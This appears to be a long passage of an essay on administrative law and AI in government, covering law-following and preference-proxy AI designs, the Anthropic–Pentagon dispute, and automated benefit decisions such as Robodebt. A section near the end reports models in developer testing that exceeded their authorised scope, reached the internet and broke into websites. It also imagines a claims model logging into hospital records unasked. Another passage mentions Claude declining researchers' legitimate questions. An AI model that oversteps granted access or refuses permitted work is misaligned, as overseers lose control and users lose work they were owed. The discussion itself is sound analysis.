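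Seidenfeld argued that agencies can do this better than Congress because their staff know more about the subject than legislators do and face less immediate political pressure. He also thought an agency's professional staff and layered structure helped, since a proposal must pass several levels of people who can ask for reasons. Congress, the president and the courts would review the results. He wanted agencies to involve the public before settling on a policy, and he wanted members of Congress and White House staff to disclose their contacts with agencies.

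This defense is more plausible than Landis's because it does not assume that experts can deduce the right policy. But good discussion among officials is not discussion among citizens. Seidenfeld saw the danger that regulators would pursue their own idea of the public interest, or that the dominant culture would crowd out everyone else, and he proposed his reforms partly in response. The reforms would make agencies listen to more people, but Finer would still ask who could overrule the officials afterward.

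Shapiro, Fisher and Wagner (2012), in *The Enlightenment of Administrative Law*, defend a related idea, "inside-out accountability". Most controls on agencies come from outside, through courts, elections and required methods of analysis. They think that a sense of mission, a commitment to public service and professional standards also restrain officials from within. They want career staff such as scientists and lawyers to set out the options honestly for political appointees and then carry out the appointees' choice, not to prevail over elected leaders. This is very close to what Weber asked of his official.

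In *The Machinery of Government*, the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath (2020) points out that in most liberal democracies the central bank is as independent as the supreme court, though it deals with a wide range of economic and social questions. He argues that a permanent civil service with this much freedom, which has to work for left-wing and right-wing governments in turn, should follow the liberal principles that underlie both: efficiency, equality and individual liberty. Verret-Hamelin (2021) writes in *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate* that, for Heath, a powerful administration can be legitimate if it protects these founding principles.

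Heath's official can appeal to liberal principles when a minister asks for a benefit test that would treat similar injuries differently. But those principles give less guidance on what the test should be. Two committed liberals could easily disagree about lowering the agency's cutoff for desk work from six hours of sitting to four, which would save money but leave more injured workers without a benefit.

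### Can experts keep to the means?

The comparison with a pilot works only if someone else has chosen the destination. Regulators often have to set some of the goals themselves, as the EPA did when it decided how cautious to be about fine particles.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required the government to keep toxic substances in workplaces at the lowest feasible levels. In 1980 the Supreme Court held, in a case about benzene, that the workplace safety agency must first find a significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The agency had to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. A toxicologist can estimate how many workers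 will die at each level of exposure, but has no special knowledge of how many deaths are too many.

The agency's next move is an even better test because Congress had stated the goal fairly clearly. Seidenfeld cites estimates that these limits cost several million to 20 million dollars per cancer death prevented. The agency responded by not starting proceedings on many toxic substances. It may have been right that the money would save more lives elsewhere, but it sharply changed the policy through what looked like routine scheduling.

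Economists face the same problem when they choose a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a benefit for each year that people have to wait for it. Imagine a rule that costs factories $100 million now and prevents 40 cancer deaths in thirty years' time. If the agency values preventing each death at $10 million, the future benefit is $400 million. Its value today is

*V* = 400 / (1 + *r*)³⁰ million dollars,

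where *r* is the discount rate. At 3 percent this comes to about $165 million, and the rule is worth its cost. At 7 percent it comes to about $53 million, and the rule fails. Nobody has changed any estimate of what benzene does to the body.

One standard formula for the discount rate is *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *g* is how fast people will get richer, *η* is how quickly an extra dollar matters less to them as they do, and *δ* is how much less we should care about a benefit just because it comes later. If *g* is 2 percent, an economist who sets *η* at 1 and *δ* at 1 percent gets a rate of 3 percent. Another who sets *η* at 2 and *δ* at 3 percent gets 7 percent. Economists could settle *g* with better forecasting, but they can't use a forecast to determine how much a death in thirty years should matter. For two decades the White House budget office told agencies to show results at both 3 and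 7 percent, figures it drew from market returns. President Biden's budget office changed the main rate to 2 percent in 2023, and President Trump ordered a return to the older guidance in 2025.

Heath might reply that cost-benefit analysis keeps officials neutral because they count what people are willing to pay for rather than what the officials admire. That is an advantage over relying on an official's hunch. But Shapiro and colleagues warn that analysts can manipulate the method to suit the policy they prefer, and adjusting a discount rate in an appendix is an easy way to do so.

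Even in these examples, experts can contribute more than opinions. If the toxicologist finds that a cheaper mask prevents as many deaths as a new ventilation system, nearly everyone has the same reason to choose the mask. Elected leaders can also set *δ* themselves once they know that it matters, as the changes in 2023 and 2025 suggest. An agency could return many of its value judgments to elected leaders in this way, but probably not all of them, because a single rule may contain dozens, and someone has to notice each one and decide that it is important enough to refer to them.

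### Do career managers do better?

Even if expertise cannot choose ends, it might make an agency better at reaching them. Finer disputed whether this required independence, since he thought answerability improved efficiency in the long run. The political scientist David Lewis tested part of the question by comparing programs run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants.

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) compared the scores that George W. Bush's budget office gave to 614 federal programs by who ran the bureau responsible for each. The scores ranged from 0 to 100 and were based on 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions, which examiners and agencies answered about each program. Results counted for half of the score, and purpose, planning and management made up the rest. Programs in bureaus run by career managers averaged 69.6, compared with 63.5 under Senate-confirmed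 appointees and 58.7 under other appointees.

Appointees may get harder jobs, so Lewis adjusted for the type and size of the program, the kind of bureau, and the politics at the time Congress created the program. A gap of 5 to 6 points remained. This is a modest difference, which would move a program near the bottom from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

Lewis also looked for the cause. About 71 percent of the career managers had worked in the bureau before they ran it, compared with 25 percent of the Senate-confirmed appointees. Career managers had also held the top job for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for the appointees. Managers with experience in the bureau scored 4 to 5 points higher, and ten more months in the job was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points. The appointees' advantages in education and business experience made no measurable difference. Their political experience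 helped only with program purpose and design, where managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher. Those managers scored no better overall.

The grades are the main weakness. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis 2012) draws on a survey in which fewer than one in five career officials involved in the grading thought it generally or almost always detected real differences between programs. More than a third thought it rarely or never did. Programs in conservative agencies also scored higher, which might mean they were better or that a Republican budget office favored them.

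Gallo and Lewis later found a similar gap, 4.7 to 6.7 points, in data on 1,016 programs. The gap remained when they used only agencies whose career officials had more confidence in the scores. Appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party scored 9 to 13 points lower than other appointees, although there were only 16 such managers.

Later research mostly supports merit systems. Oliveira, Abner and colleagues (2023), in *What does the evidence tell us about merit principles and government performance?*, reviewed 96 studies from around the world and found that governments that hire on merit, protect officials' jobs and expect impartiality generally perform better and have less corruption. Moynihan, in *Administrative Backsliding Accompanies Democratic Backsliding*, reports that a newer review of more than 1,000 papers also supports merit systems. Most of this evidence is correlational,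 and countries with good civil services tend to have other advantages too.

The evidence is much less clear about whether independence itself helps. In Lewis's study, managers with fixed terms, whom a president could not easily replace, scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. In the larger study their advantage fell to about 5 points, and it disappeared when Gallo and Lewis used only the more trusted scores. *Testing the Effects of Merit Appointments and Bureaucratic Autonomy on Governmental Performance* (2025), a study of African governments, found that merit hiring improved services such as water supply and waste disposal, but found little evidence that bureaucratic autonomy did.

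Permanent officials can also perform worse under a president they dislike. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, followed the same federal procurement officers through changes of president. When an officer's politics did not match the president's, cost overruns on the contracts he oversaw were 8 percent higher than the mean overrun. The likely reason is low morale, since an officer's ability to manage contracts does not change when a new president takes office.

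### Knowledge, norms and secure tenure

The career official in these studies knows her subject and her bureau. She also has professional norms, such as reporting results honestly and treating like cases alike, and secure tenure, so a superior who dislikes her advice cannot easily fire her for it. The traditional case for independent officials rests on all three, so it is easy to attribute to one a benefit that comes from another.

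An official can have knowledge, professional norms or job security without the other two. A consultant may know a great deal about back injuries and still write whatever report her client pays for. An honest economist without job security can refuse to falsify an estimate, but may be fired for it. A secure official with neither knowledge nor norms can be useless or partisan for thirty years. The three also reinforce one another, because people are more willing to spend years learning about a bureau if they expect to stay.

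An AI system might supply much of the knowledge without the norms or the tenure. A new appointee could ask it on her first morning how the bureau handled a similar problem in 1998, what the injury data show and which regulations would need to change. If career managers do better mainly because they already know such things, the system could remove much of their advantage, but not all of it. Experienced managers know some things that never reach the files, such as which regional office always reports its figures late and slightly too high. The files may also be misleading if the people who wrote them were not honest.

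Such a system would weaken Landis's argument the most, because he defended agencies mainly for what their specialists could learn. Legislators with good technical advice could write more of the details themselves, and Finer's principle would then require them to. Their ignorance would be a weaker excuse for broad delegation, though they would still have to agree with one another and would still fail to foresee some cases.

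Part of the case for expertise depends on experts' norms rather than their knowledge. An agency might plan to raise its lifting limit from fifty pounds to seventy, even though its own analysis predicts 9,000 more back injuries a year. The head of the agency then asks the staff to change the assumptions until the number looks better. The staff already have the information they need, so what happens next depends on whether someone will refuse and whether she can do so without losing her job. A system with the same knowledge but no norms could produce the honest estimate and the doctored one equally well, and faster than any economist.

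Professional norms sometimes require obedience, however. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, stresses that a civil servant's impartiality is not independence or neutrality. Its example is a job center employee who implements benefit changes she disagrees with. A machine could probably imitate that side of the job easily, without the loss of morale that Spenkuch and colleagues found. The norm against doctoring an estimate is harder to combine with obedience, because it matters most when a superior wants the estimate doctored.

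Secure tenure also gives an assurance of stable rules, which information cannot replace. Oliveira and colleagues describe research by Nistotskaya and Cingolani on why protected officials make regulation better. Part of the benefit comes from what the officials know, and a separate part arises because politicians cannot easily make them change course. A company may build a factory only if it believes that the next minister will not rewrite the safety rules to favor a rival. Even an expert adviser, whether a person or a program, cannot give the company that assurance if the minister can dismiss the adviser at will.

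AI could therefore remove much of the case for relying on independent officials for their knowledge, but we would still need officials who can refuse to falsify a finding. That need justifies less power than Landis wanted. An economist needs protection to report that a rule would cause 9,000 injuries, or that it passes a cost-benefit test at a 3 percent discount rate and fails at 7 percent. But her honesty and job security don't entitle her to decide which rate the public should use. The *Slaughter* majority's rejection of experts beyond the president's control is easier to defend for the choice of rate than for the injury count. Finer would leave the rate to an elected body, and Landis's argument doesn't show that an economist has a better claim to choose it.

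## What a compliant AI administrator would be

An agency that wanted an examiner with no grudges, scruples or career plans might try to replace him with compliant AI, an AI system that carries out its principal's instructions without resistance or aims of its own. The instructions will settle some cases but not others. If the system is told to pay anyone whose injury "prevents work", for example, its designers have to decide how it should handle claims where the meaning of that phrase is unclear. It could stick to the words, predict what its principal would have wanted, or obey its principal only within the law. People might call any of these systems compliant, but they would not all treat the injured warehouse worker the same way.

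### Words, wishes and laws

A literal system, such as a pension program that multiplies years of service by a fixed sum, does only what the words of its instructions require. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". That describes the pension program well, since it can't depart from its formula. It is less true of a program that has to apply the word "work", because someone must first choose what the word means.

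A preference proxy makes the decision it predicts its principal would have made. It treats instructions as only part of the evidence about what the principal wants, just as a good assistant who is told "no calls" still puts through a call from the boss's daughter.

Law-following AI carries out its principal's instructions but refuses those that would break the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed it in *Law-Following AI* (2025) for "AI agents", which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People already use computers to commit crimes, and systems this capable could commit many more for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law governing people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. An employee who forges a signature on his boss's orders is still responsible for the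 forgery. If he weren't, his boss could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them. Since nobody can fine or jail a computer program, the proposal relies on designers to make the AI refuse illegal instructions.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that officials should verify that AI systems will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving the systems government power.

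Designers would still have to decide which laws count. An early post on the idea, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, proposed only that AI comply with some defined set of human rules, because following every law seemed hard and unnecessary. One objection in the discussion was that a system that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway. This is true only if the person giving the orders wants to obey the law, and the proposal is meant for cases where he doesn't.

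A harder problem is that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on concepts such as intent, which are difficult to apply to a machine, and that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. If one examiner distrusts a clinic's reports, a few people may lose their benefits. If an AI system discounted the same reports, it would affect everyone who used the clinic, and it might be hard to show that anyone had meant to treat them unfairly.

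### Predicting a president

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve this problem. The federal government has nearly three million civilian employees, and no president can know what most of them are doing, whatever the Supreme Court says about his power to fire them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes a preference proxy that would give the president much more control. He offers it as a warning, not a plan. It would work as follows:

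1. White House staff train a model on the president's speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts, and keep adding new ones.
2. Agencies run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which checks them against what it predicts the president would want.
3. The model also generates positions on matters the president has never considered. It might check a rule on wetland permits against his energy policy, or a rule on organic labels against his priorities for farming.
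4. Staff regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use his reactions to correct it.

Rozenshtein developed the proposal in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith. He called the model an "oracle" that career officials might have to consult before acting. He also pointed out that most government decisions are small rulings on individual cases, such as benefit claims and import fees, and that a president could control these more centrally by automating them.

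Officials have already tried something like step 2. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in 2025, used a model from Meta to classify federal employees' replies to an email about returning to the office or resigning. But sorting emails is much easier than predicting what a president would think about wetlands.

Step 3 matters most for the transmission-belt ideal because the model would supply positions that the president does not hold. Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves policy has time for only 20 or 30 major issues. Suppose this president has praised both small farmers and cheap food. A stricter organic label would help some small farmers but raise prices, so his speeches could support either adopting or rejecting it. The model will produce one answer or the other, and officials may treat it as the president's opinion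 although he has never had one.

Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences well enough. He asked about a second American strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein admitted that Trump's preferences are unstable and that Trump may not have any on such a question. But he argued that a model only has to do better than the officials who now make these guesses. He thought a model would be most useful on obscure decisions, where no political appointee is trying to work out what the president wants.

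The comparison with human officials is fair, but it is hard to make on obscure issues, where Rozenshtein thinks the model would help most. We can check the model's prediction on a famous issue against what the president believes, but on an obscure one there is usually nothing to check it against until someone asks him, and he may make up his mind only then.

The feedback in step 4 would also miss many errors. Suppose a benefits agency decides two million claims a year, and the president reviews 20 of them every week. He will see 1,040 a year, or about one in 1,900. If the model consistently gets one kind of claim wrong, and 2,000 people a year make that kind of claim, he can expect to see about one of them, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that he will see none.

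Goldsmith also worried about losing what officials learn by arguing with one another. A president who valued this might train the model on the views of a secretary of state chosen for her expertise, and she might prefer to use the views of a subordinate. Rozenshtein agreed that this could happen, but thought it would still strengthen the president's control. Lower officials would then be following predictions about an unelected official, however, just as they often follow an unelected official's wishes now.

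### Sending information up

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a lawyer in the US Army, accepts that AI could concentrate presidential power but thinks it will do so mostly by sending information up to the president, not by sending copies of his opinions down. He imagines a single system in the Oval Office connected to several specialized ones, perhaps one for each department, which draw on both secret and public data. In a crisis like the one in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, a president could consult the system along with his human advisers.

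Such a system might show the president that awards for back injuries have doubled in Ohio, and he could then order the agency to tighten its test. The system would not decide the warehouse worker's claim. It would give the president information that the power to fire officials does not. It also fits the transmission-belt ideal better than Rozenshtein's proxy, since the president himself would decide whether to tighten the test.

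That advantage disappears if he accepts whatever the system recommends. DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution requires a president to exercise independent judgment, and warns that a system that flatters him could create an echo chamber. He cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would reverse a planned decision based on AI advice. SAP sells AI to businesses, so the figure may be too high, but a president would probably be tempted to defer to AI too. Officials might then faithfully carry out an order that he signed but that in effect came from the AI system.

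### The same claim under each design

Suppose the statute requires the agency to pay anyone whose injury "prevents work", and no rule defines the phrase. The warehouse worker can no longer lift boxes but could probably do a desk job. The president then directs the agency to make fewer awards than last year's 60,000, but does not say whose claims to refuse.

With a literal system, her claim depends on what the engineers took "work" to mean. If they took it to mean any job at all, the system refuses her. If they took it to mean the claimant's old job, she qualifies, and the directive affects her only through the number of awards already made. The system can obey the directive by making 59,999 awards and refusing everyone after that. It would pay her in March but might refuse her in December on the same medical file. It would do this only if the engineers had also told it to put the directive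 above the statute, which requires payment to everyone who qualifies.

The engineers could instead make the system stop and ask an official whenever a word is unclear. This might well be the best way to build it. But the official would then be deciding the claim, and the engineers would still have to choose how much doubt should make the system stop.

A preference proxy would start from the president's record. Suppose it scores each claim from 0 to 100 by how likely he would be to approve it, and pays those above 50. He has often praised people who do hard physical work, so her claim scores 55. Staff then add the directive to the training material, and claims like hers fall by 10 points. The system now refuses her claim, although neither her back nor the statute has changed. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that a model could score asylum applications in much the same way, and that one president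 could tune it to refuse nearly everyone and another to admit far more.

The agency could use the proxy to predict what Congress, rather than the president, would have wanted, but most members may never have thought about desk jobs, and those who had may have disagreed. The agency would also have to decide which elected principal the proxy should imitate before applying it to her claim.

Law-following AI would refuse to stop at 59,999 awards, because the statute entitles everyone who qualifies to payment. If Congress left the meaning of "work" to the agency, the directive could still affect it. The agency could follow the required procedure to define "work" as any job at all, and the system would then refuse her payment. If Congress did not leave that choice to the agency, courts would look for the best reading of the statute. If the best reading of "work" is her old job, the system would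 pay her even though the president wants fewer awards.

Until a court rules, the system has to predict what the law is, and its designers have to decide how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. If it refuses at 10 percent, it will block many lawful orders, and if it waits until it is 90 percent sure, it will carry out many unlawful ones. Rozenshtein includes law-following AI among his possible remedies for excessive presidential power, but says we still have to work out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

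Even perfect knowledge of the law would not always decide her claim. If the law permits both definitions and the agency has adopted neither, a law-following AI needs some other way to choose, such as a default set by its designers or a prediction of what the president would like. Law-following is therefore better understood as a limit that designers can add to a literal system or a proxy. A law-following proxy would deny her claim if the law allowed it and the president's speeches suggested that the president would want it denied.

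### Where the company comes in

When an agency buys a commercial model, its elected principals have to contend with the developer's rules as well as with engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents explaining how their models should handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of whoever builds a product with the model, and then those of the person using it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets a similar but less strict order of trust. For example, a business that deploys Claude may not turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude should refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical.

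The benefits agency would be the deployer, and the examiner would be the user. If the agency tells the model to cite a page of the medical file for every finding, and an examiner asks it to skip the citations, the model should follow the agency. If the agency tells it to mislead applicants about their right to appeal, the model should follow the company's rules and refuse.

Most people would be glad of that refusal, but no legislature passed the document it comes from. Neither Congress nor the president has a rank of its own in these documents, and a statute or directive normally reaches the model only as part of what the agency or examiner tells it. The company's rules will rarely affect an ordinary claim, and many of them forbid things that are illegal anyway. But when they conflict with what an elected principal wants, the model should follow the company.

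Models built to these rules do not fit any of the three designs exactly. They try to work out what the user meant instead of taking instructions literally. That makes them a little like preference proxies, but they serve the preferences of whoever is typing, within the limits set by the deployer and the company. They refuse many illegal requests, as law-following AI would, but they also refuse some legal ones.

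Companies add further limits in their contracts. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreements with the Defense Department rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions". If the benefits agency bought a model on the same terms, it might not be allowed to let the model decide the worker's claim at all. Its staff could still use the model to summarize her file.

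### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute over such terms reached the courts in 2026. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, the Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other companies in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked the department to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans from its permitted uses of Claude.

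The two sides did not agree, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude vendors that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

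Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under one of the statutes, along with the order to contractors, holding that the department had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

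In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said its terms of use did not allow. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought these reasons were enough, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute applied only to malicious conduct.

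The evidence of danger was not especially strong. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after installation. The court answered that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it.

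In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. While the case continues, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. By September, it was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

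Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes Hegseth telling Congress that the head of Anthropic "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". A believer in the transmission-belt ideal would agree, because nobody elected the head of Anthropic. But Anthropic could only decide what its own product could be used for. Hegseth's department could buy from other AI companies, and it soon reached agreements with some of them for "lawful operational use" of their models.

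The two exceptions also deserve different treatment. Anthropic justified the first by saying that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons. A supplier may well know more than its customer about how often its product fails, and a government that wants good advice has reason to let the supplier say so. Anthropic justified the second by saying that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. If such surveillance is illegal, law-following AI would refuse to help with it under any contract. If it is legal, Anthropic was imposing a limit that Congress had not, and Hegseth's objection is stronger.

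An agreement to allow "lawful operational use" could work very differently from law-following AI, though the two sound similar. A law-following system has to judge for itself whether an order is legal, while the agreement might leave that judgment to the department.

Elsewhere in government, Anthropic still chooses some of its customers. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on December 1 that public-sector security teams in the United States can now use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds weaknesses in software, if they first pass Anthropic's verification program.

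### Do current models stay within their instructions?

A model can also fail to comply by doing more than anyone asked. Suppose the agency tells a model to assess the worker's claim from her file. The file is incomplete, so the model logs into a hospital's records to find the missing scan. This serves the purpose of the assignment, and the assessment may even be accurate, but no one authorized the model to look there.

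The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In December, citing the news agency AFP, Dima (2026) wrote in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that since July OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported models in testing that did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some had reached the internet and broken into websites, though without major consequences so far.

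The concern has continued since OpenAI shelved its model. On November 16, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast. Two weeks after the suit, Anthropic announced that, at least until January, it would spend six more weeks calibrating each new model before large-scale training. Its chief executive said no incident at the company had prompted the decision.

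These reports show that developers cannot yet guarantee compliance, but they are a poor guide to how a model would behave in a benefits office. Developers often test models by giving them difficult tasks and a lot of freedom, whereas a system that can only read one file and draft one letter has few ways to exceed its instructions. The reports also don't include how often the models misbehaved. Even rare failures would matter in government. If a system exceeded its instructions in one claim out of 10,000, an agency that decides two million claims a year would have to find 200 such cases each year.

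Some government users already keep people in charge of the final step. Participants in an Anthropic pilot program reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. Claude can find a flaw and draft a repair, but staff who know the system have to confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it is and approve the repair. Anthropic expects this checking to become the bottleneck and advises managers to assign more people to it.

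## Where discretion goes when administration is automated

Studies of automated agencies suggest that when software replaces examiners, other people end up making the examiners' choices, earlier and for far more claimants at once. Replacing examiners therefore may not bring an agency closer to the transmission-belt ideal.

### Officials who make policy case by case

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people face to face. They have too many cases, too little time, and vague or conflicting goals, so they develop shortcuts, such as concentrating on the applicants most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

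The examiner who handles the injured warehouse worker's claim might have to close twelve files a day. He has learned that one clinic writes careful reports, so he accepts its findings and sends claimants from other clinics for a second examination, which takes four months. No statute or manual requires this, but for those claimants the four-month wait is government policy, and the examiner's superiors may never find out about it.

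Lipsky doubted that rules could replace this discretion, because cases vary too much and people often need a response to their particular circumstances. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) treats the variety of cases, which recalls Hart's point about foresight, as a problem of information. A machine that could process far more information might therefore reduce the need for officials' discretion, even if it couldn't respond to people as a good caseworker does.

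### From the caseworker to the designer

In "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined how computers had already changed this sort of work, drawing mainly on the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. At first, caseworkers decided each case from a paper file. Later they typed the facts into a form on a screen, and software guided the decision. In the final stage, computers handled nearly every case from start to finish. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner's address, and a fine goes out in the mail without any official considering the case.

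Bovens and Zouridis found that caseworkers had lost almost all their discretion, while the people who turned the law into software had gained a great deal. Suppose a statute gives a larger grant to students who live away from home. Someone has to decide whether the computer will rely on the population register or the student's statement, and what it will do if the two conflict. A caseworker could have decided this for each student individually, but the software's designer decides it in advance for all of them.

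Student grants and traffic fines are unusually easy to automate because most of the facts are already in a database. This is much less true of disability claims, and no computer in 2002 could have made sense of a doctor's letter. Language models now can, so agencies can automate judgments they once had to leave to people, and the people who design these systems have even more to decide.

### What a designer has to settle

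Suppose the benefits agency orders a system to find fraudulent disability claims. The statute says only that the agency must recover money that people obtained by fraud. Whether the system follows its instructions literally, predicts the president's wishes or refuses unlawful orders, its designers have to answer at least these questions:

1. Which records will the system use? Tax records cover nearly everyone but may show only a year's total earnings. Payslips show each week, but the agency has to collect them.
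2. What will happen when a record is missing or a claimant doesn't answer a letter? The agency could keep paying her, suspend her benefit, or treat her silence as an admission.
3. How many honest people may the agency accuse in order to catch one more fraud?
4. What score will count as suspicious?
5. How can a claimant challenge the result, who will read her challenge, and will the agency pay her in the meantime?

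Congress could answer some of these questions, and the head of the agency could answer the rest in a public rule. If they don't, whoever writes the technical specification will answer them, and that person may work for a contractor. How the government pays the contractor can also affect the answers. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a program in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, that rewards vendors for using AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. The paper points out that the government could use the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster.

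### One cutoff and 100,000 claims

Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and the agency accuses everyone whose claim scores above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 70, the agency catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims but also accuses 5 percent of the 99,000 honest claimants. With a cutoff of 90, it catches 60 percent of the fraudulent claims and accuses 0.5 percent of the honest claimants.

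| | Cutoff of 70 | Cutoff of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest people accused | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of the accused who are honest | 85% | 45% |

At the lower cutoff, about 85 percent of the people the system accuses are innocent, because honest claimants far outnumber dishonest ones. The agency could still truthfully advertise the system as 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, although a system that accused nobody would be 99 percent accurate.

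Lowering the cutoff from 90 to 70 catches 300 more frauds but leads to accusations against 4,455 more honest people, or about 15 for each extra fraud. This is worth doing only if missing a fraud is at least about 15 times as bad as accusing an honest person. That comparison is a value judgment, as it was with the risk from benzene, and it depends partly on what an accusation involves. A polite request for one more payslip does little harm, but someone who loses a benefit for six months might lose her home.

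If examiners check each suspicious claim before accusing anyone, the cutoff may depend on the budget. Suppose one check takes a working day and an examiner works 225 days a year. The agency then needs 26 examiners at a cutoff of 70 but only five at 90. An agency with five examiners might choose 90 for that reason alone, or choose 70 and check the claims badly.

Human examiners have cutoffs too. One may suspect everybody and another nobody, and neither could tell you his error rate.

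### Robodebt: a policy against the statute

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because of the data its designers used and what they had the system do when better evidence was missing. From 2015, the government tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. The law based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for the year. If the person didn't supply better evidence, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

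Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported that she had no income while claiming. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. The government then bills her for benefits she was fully entitled to. To avoid the debt, she may have to find payslips several years old.

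The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the statute, but the proposal that reached the cabinet indicated that the law did not need to change. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded in a court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

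The Robodebt software did what it was designed to do, and its designers were carrying out a policy that ministers had approved to save money. But Parliament had required the agency to use each fortnight's income. Carrying out the government's policy therefore meant breaking Parliament's law, even though Australian ministers answer to Parliament.

The Federal Court, which approved a settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay an additional A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and give people a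 clear way to seek review.

### MiDAS: silence as evidence of fraud

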